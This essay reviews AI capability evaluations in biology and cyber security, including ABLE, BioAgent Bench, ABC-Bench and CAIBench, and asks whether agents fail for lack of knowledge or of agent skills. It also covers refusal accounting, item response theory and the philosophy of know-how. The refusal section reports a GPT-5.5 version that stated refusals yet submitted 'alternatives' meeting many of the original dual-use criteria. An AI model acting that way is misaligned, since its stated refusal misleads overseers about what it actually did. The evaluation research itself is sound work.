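| Find the protein's structure | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Fetch and prepare the structure file | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Identify the parts that must not change | 0.48 | 0.55 | not tested |
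| Develop a design strategy | 0.20 | 0.30 | not tested |
| Choose a design tool | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Run the design tool | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Choose a tool to check the designs | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Pick the best designs from the predictions | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The agents beat the experts at planning and at interpreting results, but their lead disappeared when they had to run the design tool. On that task, experts who had used such tools before averaged 0.94, compared with 0.72 for the others. The planning scores slightly overstate the agents' lead, because the experts had only an hour and the headline score rewards complete coverage of the main steps. All the models did much worse on the details of the plan, and none wrote a plan that covered everything the later tasks required.

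Cai and colleagues count a model as successful on the whole workflow if it got a perfect score at least once in ten tries on each of the eight practical tasks. Only Gemini 3 Pro managed this. They also suggest estimating the chance of getting through the workflow in one go by multiplying the rates of perfect scores. Gemini 3 Pro was perfect every time on four tasks, and on the others its rates were 30%, 30%, 50% and 60%. This gives

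0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.027,

or a little under 3%. Claude Sonnet 4's estimate is zero, because it never got a perfect score for identifying the parts that must not change. An imperfect answer might be good enough in practice, which would make the true chance higher. On the other hand, each prompt supplied the correct answers from earlier steps where they mattered, while an agent on its own would have to build on its own errors.

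Most of the loss comes from two tasks, identifying the parts that must not change and developing the design strategy. If Gemini 3 Pro had been perfect on both, its estimated chance would have been 30%. Both tasks only require the agent to search the web, combine what it finds and submit an answer, without running any biological software, so difficulty with tools is a poor explanation for the low scores. Cai and colleagues say that the models had a strong understanding of structural biology and were held back mostly by problems with the software environment. That may well be true of tasks such as picking the best designs, but for the design strategy, a lack of knowledge or judgement seems more likely.

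The results on that task call for caution. No expert attempted it, so nobody knows whether 0.30 would be a bad score for a person. The grader also compares each strategy with a list of findings from published studies, so a sensible strategy that wasn't on the list would lose marks.

Some of the weaker models provide clearer evidence that low scores can hide competence. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 often stopped early, without calling a tool or following up on their own plans. When Cai and colleagues left those runs out, Kimi K2's average for running the design tool rose from 0.48 to 0.96 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 0.29 to 0.97, both above the expert average. Only a few runs were left in some cases, but the size of the change suggests that the models knew how to use the tool and often failed to start. Both models still scored zero for the design strategy when the early stops were left out.

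GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 0.89 for identifying the parts that must not change, the best result of any model, but 0.00 for running the design tool. It hardly used its search tool for the first task, and Cai and colleagues suspect that it was reciting the answer from its training data.

The ABLE results come from models released in 2025. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, tested seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek v4 Pro. The researchers first asked them 61 questions about which biological tool to use. Of these, 32 asked for a tool with a particular function, and six of the seven models scored above 80% on them when they could choose from a list. The other 29 described a design problem, and every model did worse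 on them, even those that refused few or no questions. The two sets differ in content as well as context, so the second may simply have been harder.

The agents then had to operate two tools from their code repositories. For EVEscape, which predicts how mutations affect a virus's ability to escape antibodies, they had to reproduce calculations from a published paper after the testers had removed the results. For ESM3, a protein-design model, they had to work through the steps of generating new versions of proteins, including green fluorescent protein, a harmless and very well studied laboratory standard. The testers checked whether the agents followed a sensible procedure with ESM3, but not whether the new proteins would work.

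Most of the agents that agreed to do the EVEscape task could complete it, though not every time. The marking was strict, requiring answers within 0.01 of the correct value. Failures often came from a single data-handling mistake or a small calculation error by an agent that had already described the code's purpose correctly. Lee and colleagues think a careful person could prevent many of these failures by checking the agent's work and asking questions, even without knowing the tool beforehand, but they did not test this.

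To test whether extra biological information helped, each agent was given several versions of the prompt, from a bare description of the task to detailed biological guidance. If the agents had failed because they didn't know enough biology, the more detailed prompts should have improved their results. More detail generally helped with green fluorescent protein, but not reliably elsewhere, and many agents seemed to do worse with more information when they used ESM3 on an influenza protein.

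This is evidence against a general shortage of biological knowledge, but the agents may still lack other knowledge. Lee and colleagues note that the added details did not address the errors the agents were making. A better explanation of the biology will not help an agent that misunderstands how the repository labels its data. That agent lacks knowledge the task requires, but few biologists would have thought to provide it.

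Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which the team expected to be among the most capable models, refused most of the EVEscape attempts, so the best agents are again largely missing from the results. The agents that did take part still did far better than those in an older OpenAI test that Lee and colleagues mention. In that test, which involved a task with AlphaFold, a specially trained version of GPT-4o succeeded 10% of the time and o1 never did. The tasks are different, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

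### Complete data analyses

Of the biology tests, *BioAgent Bench* most closely resembles ordinary work from start to finish. In each of its ten tasks, the agent must turn raw data, such as DNA or RNA sequences, into a finished table of results. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of the required steps, and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed more than 90%. The best open-weight model, GLM-4.7, completed 82.5%, and others completed as little as 65%.

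These figures are much better than those for the hacking challenges, but a completed step may still be wrong. The language model that marked the work was instructed to give more weight to evidence of completion than to numerical accuracy, partly because analysts can reasonably choose different methods and get different answers from the same data. Also, only four of the ten tasks have results that a marker can simply pass or fail.

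A better sign of reliability is whether an agent gets the same answer twice. *BioAgent Bench* ran GPT-5.2 four times on most of the tasks. It compared lists of items, such as genes, using the Jaccard index, the number of items that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.43. Two runs would get this score if each named 100 genes and they agreed on 60, because together they would name 140 different genes (60/140 = 0.43). Both runs would have produced a complete table, but a biologist who followed up on every gene in one would study 40 genes that the other had left out.

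The team also tampered with the inputs. The agent noticed corrupted data in seven of the ten tasks, and in two tasks it used decoy files that it should have ignored. So it could build the right sort of pipeline and still fail to notice bad input data. A person with this weakness would easily pass a written test on sequencing methods.

To find out whether knowledge or agent skills held the weaker models back, the team asked each model to write a plan for every task without carrying it out. Models with better plans tended to complete more steps, with a correlation of 0.61. In a linear fit, plan quality accounts for about 37% of the variation in completion (0.61² ≈ 0.37). Some models, such as Gemini 3 Pro, did well without good plans. The team concludes that a model needs some domain knowledge and that, once it has that, agent skills are the main bottleneck for open-weight models.

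I would state the second part of this conclusion more weakly. The open-weight models generally wrote worse plans too, so they may have lacked both knowledge and agent skills. In the logs the team inspected, some of these models got stuck in loops of error correction or quit early, which suggests poor agent skills, but the team did not count how often this happened. A written plan is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, since it can leave out details that the model would have remembered once it saw the data.

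### Chemistry

No public test appears to measure whether an agent can carry out hazardous chemistry from start to finish. The UK AI Security Institute's chemistry scores come from written questions. They show that models know a lot of chemistry, but not whether an agent can use that knowledge.

The biology results can't substitute for the missing chemistry results. They range from perfect scores to zero depending on the task, so biology has no single gap that could be applied to chemistry, and nobody has established which biology tasks most resemble a chemist's work. The lack of chemistry results is also not evidence that models can't do the tasks. Developers may have run such tests and kept the results private because publishing them could be hazardous.

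### What separates the tasks

Coding ability explains little of the pattern among the leading models. Two of them wrote perfect robot programs in every run, while several of the human experts lost marks for programming errors. Coding ability matters more for weaker models. In the protein-design tests, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 235B chose a suitable design tool whenever they attempted the question, but scored only 0.00 and 0.03 when they had to run one. Testing only these two models would suggest that AI has biological knowledge but can't act on it.

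Whether a published method exists is a better predictor of an agent's success. Agents did well at Gibson assembly and standard data analyses, and among the hacking challenges they got furthest with the familiar types. They did worse on the DNA task without a protocol, unusual hacking challenges and robot tasks. But published information is not always enough. The agents could search for the published studies relevant to the protein-design strategy, yet the best average score was 0.30. An agent working from studies rather than a protocol has to decide which findings matter and how to combine them.

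Agents beat the experts at two tasks that take open-ended judgement, planning the protein work and picking the best designs. In both, the prompt specified what the agent had to judge. When it picked the best designs, for example, it received predictions for eight candidates and had to name three. Agents were less dependable when the prompt didn't indicate that a decision was needed, as when a data file was corrupt or when an attack had stopped making progress and it was time to try something else.

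Task length may also explain part of the apparent difference between biology and cyber security. In the biology tests where agents beat experts, each task was a single step and the agent started from correct inputs. In a hacking challenge, each stage depends on the one before. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and cannot recover from an error, it will complete eight steps in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). The best agents did complete the long data analyses in *BioAgent Bench*, but these follow standard methods and the marking was lenient about accuracy. *BioAgent Bench* had no expert baseline, so it's unclear how often a trained bioinformatician would have finished the same analyses or noticed the corrupted files.

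## Whether the two scores can be compared

The lack of an expert baseline matters even more when someone subtracts a task score from a question score and calls the difference a gap. If a model answers 70% of a set of questions correctly and completes 30% of a set of tasks, the difference is 40 points. Harder questions or easier tasks would shrink that difference without any change in the model.

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report headline scores for CAIBench of about 70% on knowledge tests and 20–40% in attack-and-defence contests, but the two figures are hard to compare. Most of the knowledge questions are multiple choice, and a model guessing among four options would get about 25% right. The contest figure is the share of machines won, so two evenly matched agents can't average more than 50% each, however good they are. That share also depends on the opponent. alias1 won no more than 30%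 of the machines against GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, but in a smaller contest on two easy machines it won both against Google's Gemini CLI.

The ordinary success rates have a similar problem, because the size of the gap depends on which two tests one picks. For alias1, the gap is 5 points between SecEval and the basic hacking challenges, but 67 points between CyberMetric and the robot challenges.

Human scores on both kinds of test would help to interpret these differences, but CAIBench has none. It rates its challenges from one star, for beginners, to five, for elite competitors, but these ratings are only judgements about who should be able to solve each challenge. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues acknowledge that only studies comparing agents with working professionals could establish whether the scores reflect professional competence.

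Suppose that professionals answered 65% of the questions correctly and won 25% of the machines against the same opponents. A model that scored 70% and 30% would be slightly ahead of them on both, and the 40-point difference between its scores would only mean that the contests were hard. If the professionals had won 90% of the machines, the same model would still be slightly ahead on the questions but 60 points behind on the machines.

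### Two scores on an expert scale

Biology has enough human scores for a rough comparison. o3's 43.8% on VCT and Claude Sonnet 4's 0.51 on ABC-Bench's robot task look much better when compared with expert baselines, though both look mediocre on their own. The average expert score on VCT comes from Epoch AI, and the baseline for the robot task comes from Liu and colleagues.

| | VCT | Robot task |
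|---|---|---|
| Model | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Model's score | 43.8% | 0.51 |
| Experts' average | 22.1% | 0.20 |
| Model's percentile among experts | 94th | 90th |
| Number of experts | 36 | 9 |
| Scoring | All or nothing on each question | Partial credit |

o3 scored about twice the experts' average and Claude Sonnet 4 about two and a half times. Their percentiles are only four points apart, so on this scale the robot result is about as good as the virology result.

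However, the scores come from different models, and either model might have done much worse on the other test. The experts also differed, as VCT used virologists and the robot task used biologists who could program in Python.

The robot task also had only nine experts, so the 90th percentile means roughly that eight scored lower than the model and one did not. If the nine were a random sample of such biologists, the 95% confidence interval for the share that Claude Sonnet 4 would beat runs from 52% to almost 100%. The same calculation for o3, with 36 virologists, gives 81% to 99%. The two models could therefore be at quite different levels relative to experts.

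Percentiles also can't distinguish between models that beat everyone. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.73 on the robot task and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 1.00, but both are at the 100th percentile.

### How a weak baseline can hide a gap

If experts score low on an autonomous task for reasons that have little to do with their subject, a mediocre agent can get a high percentile. It then appears to do as well on the task as on the questions, even though it can't do the job reliably. On the robot task, the experts averaged 0.20 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.51. If the experts had averaged 0.70, Claude's score would have been below average, and the same programs would have counted as evidence of a gap.

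Liu and colleagues think the coding format may have caused this to some extent. They also suspect that early feedback would have raised scores on later tasks, since people might have spent less time on background research and more on checking their answers. The experts received $200 per completed task if they made a reasonable effort, so they had no financial reason to perfect their work.

The experts and the agents also worked under different conditions, and nobody has measured the net effect of these differences. Some favoured the experts, who had an older version of the instructions with more hints about biology and methods. Liu and colleagues also corrected simple syntax errors in the experts' programs before marking them. Other differences favoured the agents. Their instructions for the robot task included a step to test the program in a simulator and fix any errors, while the experts'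 instructions had no mention of the simulator. On the DNA fragment task, the experts had to write a function that would work for any sequence, while the agents only had to submit fragments for the one they were given.

Testing biologists on tasks that require programming can be fair. Anyone who wants this robot to assemble DNA needs a program for it, so a biologist who can't write one faces a real obstacle. The coding requirement is harder to justify for fragment design, and Liu and colleagues recommend that future baselines let people use their usual tools.

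A weak baseline on the question test can instead make a gap look larger than it is. If SecureBio had given VCT to laboratory teams rather than lone virologists and the teams had scored 50%, o3 would have scored below them. A mediocre result on an autonomous task would then no longer look like a failure to use superior knowledge.

### Partial credit

VCT gives credit only for a completely correct answer, while ABC-Bench gives some credit for each criterion an agent meets. If the robot task had four checks of equal weight, a program that passed three would score 0.75 with partial credit and zero without it. An agent that passed each check 80% of the time, independently of the others, would average 0.80 with partial credit and about 0.41 (0.8⁴) without it.

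The direction of the gap can depend on whether the VCT is scored by whole question or by single statement. o3 scored 43.8% on whole questions. If every question had six independent statements, that would correspond to getting about 87% of single statements right. Claude Sonnet 4's 0.51 is 7 points above o3's whole-question score but 36 points below the single-statement estimate.

Percentiles avoid most of this problem, since the experts' answers are marked by the same rule as the model's. But a different rule can still change the ranking. Suppose an expert always meets half the criteria, while an agent is perfect in half its runs and fails completely in the rest. With partial credit, both average 0.50. Without it, the expert averages zero and the agent still averages 0.50. Claude Sonnet 4's scores on the robot task varied almost as much as this agent's.

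### Refusals

Suppose a model scores 80% on a question test without refusing anything. It is then given an autonomous task 100 times, refuses 40 times and averages 80% on the other 60. If the testers leave out the refusals, its task score is 80% and there is no gap. If they count each refusal as zero, its task score is 48% (0.6 × 80%) and the gap is 32 points. Such a gap can easily arise, because some models refuse only when they have tools.

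ABC-Bench leaves refused samples out of its scores. It counts a sample as refused if the provider's system blocks it, or if the agent cites safety concerns and submits no answer or only a partial one. It publishes the refusal rates separately, so anyone can recalculate the scores with refusals counted as zero. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score for DNA fragments would then fall to 0.42, and the model would drop from first place to sixth out of eight. The robot scores would change much less, because only GPT-5.4 refused any of those samples, and it refused 10% of them.

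Leaving refused questions out of a score can also mislead, because they may be harder than the rest. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, a written test of practical laboratory methods, but it scored higher on the remainder than GPT-5.5 did on the whole test. Claude Opus 4 may be better at molecular biology, or it may have refused the harder questions. Comparing the two models only on questions they both answered would help to settle this.

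A model sometimes refuses a task but does the work anyway. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused 23% of the samples in ABC-Bench's dual-use design task, but it usually still submitted a partly correct answer. In the planning task of ABLE, SecureBio's protein-design benchmark, it stated a refusal in every run, then often offered an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. Excluding the runs with refusals would leave no score for the planning task, and counting them as zero would ignore an ability the model had shown. SecureBio reported GPT-5.5's ABC-Bench results both with refusals counted as zero and with refusals excluded.

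### Separating difficulty from ability

Item response theory is a statistical method for separating a test's difficulty from the test-taker's ability. As Livingston explains in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, it lets examiners give people different questions and still report scores that account for how hard each person's questions were.

The method gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question or task (an "item") a difficulty, b, on the same scale. The chance of success depends on the difference between them:

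P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises as ability passes the item's difficulty. If a is 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2. If every test question had a difficulty of 0 and every autonomous task had a difficulty of 2, the model would score 46 percentage points lower on the tasks, even though its ability was the same on both.

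Multiple-choice items need an adjustment for guessing. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) sets the minimum chance of success at 1/k for a question with k options and at zero for a free-response question.

Researchers estimate the abilities and difficulties from the right and wrong answers of many models, looking for the values that best explain the pattern. An item that only the strongest models get right receives a high difficulty. An item on which weak models do as well as strong ones has a discrimination close to zero. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), which used a simpler correlation method, found items in the multiple-choice test MMLU on which some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse. Such an item may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key.

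The theory also measures how much information an item provides about a model, which *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives as a²P(1 − P). If a is 1, an item that the model has a 50% chance of passing provides 0.25 units of information, and an item it has a 99% chance of passing provides about 0.01. About 25 of the easy items would provide as much information as one well-matched item, but every item counts equally towards the percentage score.

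In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, which RAND published in August 2026, Ellison, Lee and colleagues applied item response theory to biology benchmarks. They found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but some still separate the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are theorised to be relevant to real-world risks. Item response theory can't confirm that relevance, which is a judgement about the tasks.

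An overall percentage can obscure gains of this kind. Suppose all recent models answer the same 80 of a test's 100 questions correctly, and a new model gets 10 of the other 20 right when its predecessor got 5. Its success on the hard questions has doubled, but its overall score has risen only from 85% to 90%. That score can rise by at most another 10 points, while a score on an autonomous task might still rise from 30% to 80%. The gap between the two would then narrow partly because the question test had few questions left that models got wrong.

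The item response theory formula above can't measure the gap directly, even if enough models attempt both the questions and the tasks, because it gives each model a single ability for both knowing and doing. Researchers can test whether a single ability is enough. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this for safety benchmarks, where one underlying factor explained 47% of the variation in models' abilities and three explained 77%. If two abilities explained question and task results much better than one, this would be evidence that the two kinds of test measure different things.

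That result still wouldn't show how large the gap is. When researchers estimate two separate abilities, they usually set the zero point of each scale at the average of the models tested. A model could therefore be average on both scales even if every model knew far more than it could do. Human experts would have to take both tests to provide a common reference point.

Data on autonomous tasks is also scarce. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had up to 192 models and more than 5,000 items, while ABC-Bench has eight models and three tasks. Treating each step of a task as a separate item would not solve this. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that the theory assumes items are independent once ability is taken into account, and that some AI benchmarks may not satisfy this assumption. Steps in an autonomous task often won't be independent,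 since one early mistake can make all the later steps fail.

### What a valid comparison needs

SecureBio's April 2026 tests of GPT-5.5 come closer to a valid comparison than pairing o3 with Claude Sonnet 4, because they cover one model within about a week and have expert baselines for both kinds of test. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, higher than every expert, and refused no questions. It also beat the median expert on all three ABC-Bench tasks and did at least as well as GPT-5.4, which had already outscored all nine experts on the robot task. These results show no obvious gap, but a percentile doesn't measure how far a model is above the best expert.

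SecureBio judged the model's biological reasoning strong but noticed simple errors in its tool use, such as wrong indentation in a submitted program. Liu and colleagues had corrected that kind of error for the human experts. A fair comparison would correct such errors for both the model and the experts, or for neither.

The two tests also cover different material. The written test covers methods such as bacterial transformation and western blotting, while ABC-Bench tests DNA design and assembly. A model could know one area better than the other. A valid comparison would need written questions about the procedure the agent has to carry out, and would use the same version of the model in both tests at about the same date.

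Ideally, far more than nine experts would each take both tests with their usual tools. If a model then outscored 90 of 100 experts on the questions but only 40 of them on the task, it would be worse at the work, relative to experts, than at answering questions about it. The testers would also need to report how often the model refused on each test, and its scores with and without those refusals, so that readers could tell how much of the drop came from refusals.

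## What theories of knowledge and skill predict

Even a perfectly fair comparison would show only that a model is worse at the work than at the questions, not why. Psychologists have the same difficulty with infants and animals, which often fail tests for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, and their findings mostly support masked competence. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether knowing how to do something is more than knowing facts about it, and some of the best arguments for a knowledge shortfall come from that debate.

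### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do when they have to use it. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas someone who speaks only English and can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge. Firestone (2020) gave these examples in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* and argued that researchers should make the same distinction when a machine fails at something people can do.

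Psychologists distinguish a missing ability from an obstacle to showing it by removing the obstacle and testing again. Babies have poor control of their hands, so dropping their toys doesn't show that they don't know things fall. When researchers showed them objects that either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, they stared longer at the floating ones, which suggests that they expected those objects to fall. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so other researchers taught a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because he still failed without the vocal obstacle, it became more likely that he lacked the ability.

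Firestone describes similar cases in image recognition. Some networks confidently labelled a meaningless pattern as a crossword puzzle, but they could only choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from the same list, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. In another case, nine networks could easily learn to judge whether two shapes were touching, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Neither visual acuity nor the choice of labels could explain this second failure.

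Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, apply the idea to language models. They informally define a task demand as a feature of a test that makes it harder for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. For example, turning sums into word problems adds a task demand to an arithmetic test, but using larger numbers does not, because handling larger numbers is part of arithmetic.

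Researchers tested 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, measuring each ability in two ways. For example, they asked a model which of two sentences was more grammatical, then checked which sentence it gave the higher probability. The second method doesn't require the model to understand a question, and it generally produced higher scores. The difference was larger for smaller models in all four areas tested, although this effect was not statistically significant for problems with a tempting wrong answer. Partly trained versions of one model showed a similar pattern: the less demanding method detected abilities earlier in training.

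For tests marked right or wrong, Hu and Frank measured the difference in log odds:

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is accuracy with the less demanding method and p₂ is accuracy with the more demanding one. Scores of 90% and 75% have odds of 9 and 3, so the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. Scores of 60% and 33% give the same gap. A 15-point difference near the top of the scale therefore counts as much as a 27-point difference in the middle, so this measure is better than subtraction when question scores are close to the maximum.

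If weak agent skills hide competence in the same way, the gap between question scores and task success should shrink as models become more capable. But a lack of knowledge could produce the same trend, because more capable models usually know more. The models in this experiment were small by current standards and never used tools, so applying the result to agents is reasoning by analogy.

### What it means for a model to have a capability

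Removing obstacles raises the question of how much help a model can have before its success stops being its own. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. By "trying" they mean only that the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task. A model told to answer "57" to every question will get 23 + 34 right, but it isn't adding, and its answer would stay the same if 34 were changed to 35. A model that is adding should change its answer when the numbers change and keep it when only the wording does.

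On this account, the scaffold is usually a background condition, so a model that succeeds in a better scaffold already had the capability. Runs in which an agent refuses or never starts are not attempts, so they don't count against it. This supports Cai and colleagues' decision to recalculate scores without the runs that stopped early. However, Harding and Sharadin warn that success is weaker evidence of capability when a model attempts only a narrow range of cases.

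They also consider a content filter that blocks every harmful output. The model keeps its general ability, but the filter masks it, so the system as a whole can't do the harmful thing. This fits the strict inability argument of Goemans and colleagues, which has to hold without any safeguards.

The phrase "some background conditions" is hard to apply. Testers can't try every condition, so repeated failures never quite prove that a capability is missing. A prompt could also contain the answer. Harding and Sharadin rule that out because a model that repeats the prompt isn't trying to do the task, but a detailed laboratory protocol falls somewhere between an ordinary prompt and one that gives the answer. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. Taken literally, that would make a capability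 latent even if the prompt had to supply many facts the model didn't know. Masked competence is narrower because it requires the model to have the domain knowledge already.

### Knowing that and knowing how

Most of the philosophical debate about practical knowledge goes back to Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out several of his arguments. One is that nobody could make a stupid player clever just by telling him truths. Another is that if acting intelligently always required thinking of a relevant truth first, there would be a regress. That thinking could also be intelligent or stupid, so it would require earlier thinking, and nobody could ever begin.

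Ryle also borrowed an example from Lewis Carroll, in which a student understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true. The student accepts this too but still doesn't draw the conclusion. Adding more truths of the same kind won't help, because the student can't make the inference. In Ryle's words, knowing a rule "is realized in performances which conform to the rule". An agent could be in a similar position if its prompt told it to stop when the data were corrupt but it couldn't recognise corrupt data.

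In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) replied that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Roughly, a person knows how to swim if there is some way of swimming that they know is a way to swim. They answered the regress by arguing that only intentional actions have to draw on know-how. A driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red without deliberately contemplating it, so no chain of prior thoughts begins.

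The obvious objection to treating know-how as knowledge of facts is that a pupil can watch a swimmer, learn from an instructor that this is a way to swim, and still drown. Defenders of the view often answer that the pupil knows the fact but not in a practical way. Critics find this answer obscure, or suspect that it brings back Ryle's know-how under another name. Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that it doesn't adequately solve the problem. Carlotta Pavese's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, is the most useful for thinking about agents. She compares practical knowledge to a computer program, which breaks a task into operations that the system can already carry out. The same protocol could then give know-how to one agent but not another, because only the first can perform every step.

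Both sides accept that someone can know the facts in a textbook and still fail at the work, so high scores on factual questions don't establish know-how. Whether a failure reflects masked competence or a knowledge shortfall depends less on which side is right than on whether the missing know-how belongs to the field. Recognizing a failed DNA assembly is domain knowledge, even if nobody can reduce it to a list of facts, whereas saving notes between steps is a general skill.

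Language models can state a rule and fail to use it, even in tasks that require no tools. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. They then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, write an example, and edit one so that it did or didn't fit. Even for concepts they had defined correctly, they failed about 40% of the writing and editing tasks. When judging examples, they were wrong about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper reports this result as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means chance.

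Mancoridis and colleagues explain why an exam that works for people might not work for models. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of predictable ways. Let F_h be the set of ways people interpret the concept, including the correct interpretation, f\*. A good exam is a set of questions S such that anyone with an interpretation in F_h who answers every question correctly must have f\*. But a model may have an interpretation outside F_h that gives the right answers on S and wrong ones elsewhere. If so, a question that separates good virologists from bad ones may not do the same for models.

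This seriously challenges comparisons with experts, but the experiment doesn't apply equally to every test. Defining a concept is an easy way to show knowledge of it, while VCT's questions are about particular experiments that went wrong, so a model that could only recite definitions would do badly. When Mancoridis and colleagues also required correct judgements on several examples, models passed ten further ones only modestly more often. That is a strict standard, though, since a model with 90% accuracy would get all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The study also had no human comparison group, and its models date from 2024 and early 2025.

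### Tacit knowledge and the dispute over weapons

People can describe much of their know-how, even if a description isn't enough to pass it on. But in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that we know more than we can tell. People can recognise a familiar face in a crowd, for example, but usually can't say how. If part of an expert's skill is like this, it won't be written down anywhere, and a model that learns mainly from text may never acquire it.

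Researchers also use "tacit" more loosely, for things that experts could write down but rarely do. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the WMDP-Biology questions, claims that they test some types of tacit knowledge, such as the knowledge needed to troubleshoot a laboratory experiment. The questions can only test tacit knowledge in this looser sense, because their answers have been put into words. High scores on them are therefore weak evidence of tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense.

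The distinction matters in a long dispute about weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on judgement that designers learn through practice and from one another. They suggested that if a whole generation stopped doing the work, some of the ability could disappear even though the documents survived. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that past biological weapons programmes with plenty of money and materials still struggled, partly because secrecy and poor management stopped know-how from spreading.

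Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey disagree in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025). They argue that determined people have completed technically difficult attacks without formal training, and that much of the knowledge analysts call tacit can be put into words, which would allow a model to pass it on.

Neither kind of history is conclusive. A weapons programme can fail for many reasons at once, so it is hard to tell how much missing know-how contributed. The individuals who succeeded are a selected group, and their projects may have been easier than producing a biological weapon. The older programmes also had nothing like current AI models, which can immediately answer questions about a failed experiment. Those answers could replace some of a colleague's explanations, but not the experience of watching the colleague do the work by hand. *The Reality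 of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued more broadly that access to information is only one part of the path to harm, and that nobody had yet shown in detail how it affects the other parts.

A lack of tacit judgement might explain some of an agent's failures, even on tasks that need no physical skill. An experienced security tester may sense which lead is worth following without being able to justify it, and a model trained only on accounts of finished attacks might lack this sense.

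### Predictions

Suppose an agent succeeds only when its domain knowledge and agent skills are both adequate, and that the two are independent. An expert with poor agent skills might have adequate knowledge in 90% of runs and adequate skills in 30%, which gives a success rate of 27% (0.9 × 0.3). An agent with adequate skills in 90% of runs but adequate knowledge in only 30% would also succeed in 27%, so testers couldn't tell the two apart by their task scores. If testers removed the need for agent skills, the expert's success rate would rise to 90% and the other agent's to only 30%. If they instead supplied all the missing knowledge, the expert would reach 30% and the other agent 90%. A third agent, with adequate knowledge in 52% of runs and adequate skills in 52%, would also start at 27%, and either change would raise it to 52%.

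*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which deals with models that process images as well as text, gives a formal version of this method. It defines a model's capability on a task X as

Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a))

where A is the state of the task's prerequisites and "do" means that the testers set that state themselves. They can supply nothing, supply correct prerequisites or supply corrupted ones. If success rises from 30% to 80% with correct prerequisites, the model could usually do the step itself and was mostly failing at what came before it.

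The table applies this reasoning to four changes that testers could make.

| Change to the test | Masked competence predicts | Knowledge shortfall predicts | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove execution but keep the scientific content | A large improvement | Little improvement, with the same subject errors in text | The written version may point out a problem the agent had to notice |
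| Supply domain facts but keep execution | Little improvement | A large improvement | The facts may be the wrong ones, or may come with a ready-made plan |
| Improve the tools or scaffold without adding domain content | A large improvement | Little improvement | Error messages and search tools can supply domain facts |
| Have a capable person carry out the steps | Success, even if the person doesn't know the field | Failure where the model's advice is wrong or incomplete | The person may correct the advice without mentioning it |

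These predictions are about averages over many runs. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model may fail a single item because the wording is ambiguous or because its answer was misread, so one failure is not enough to diagnose the cause.

When testers give an agent facts and it doesn't improve, the result is particularly hard to interpret. For example, the biological detail that Lee and colleagues added to their prompts didn't address the agents' errors. Testers could make the test fairer by finding out from failed runs what the agent got wrong, then supplying the facts needed to correct it.

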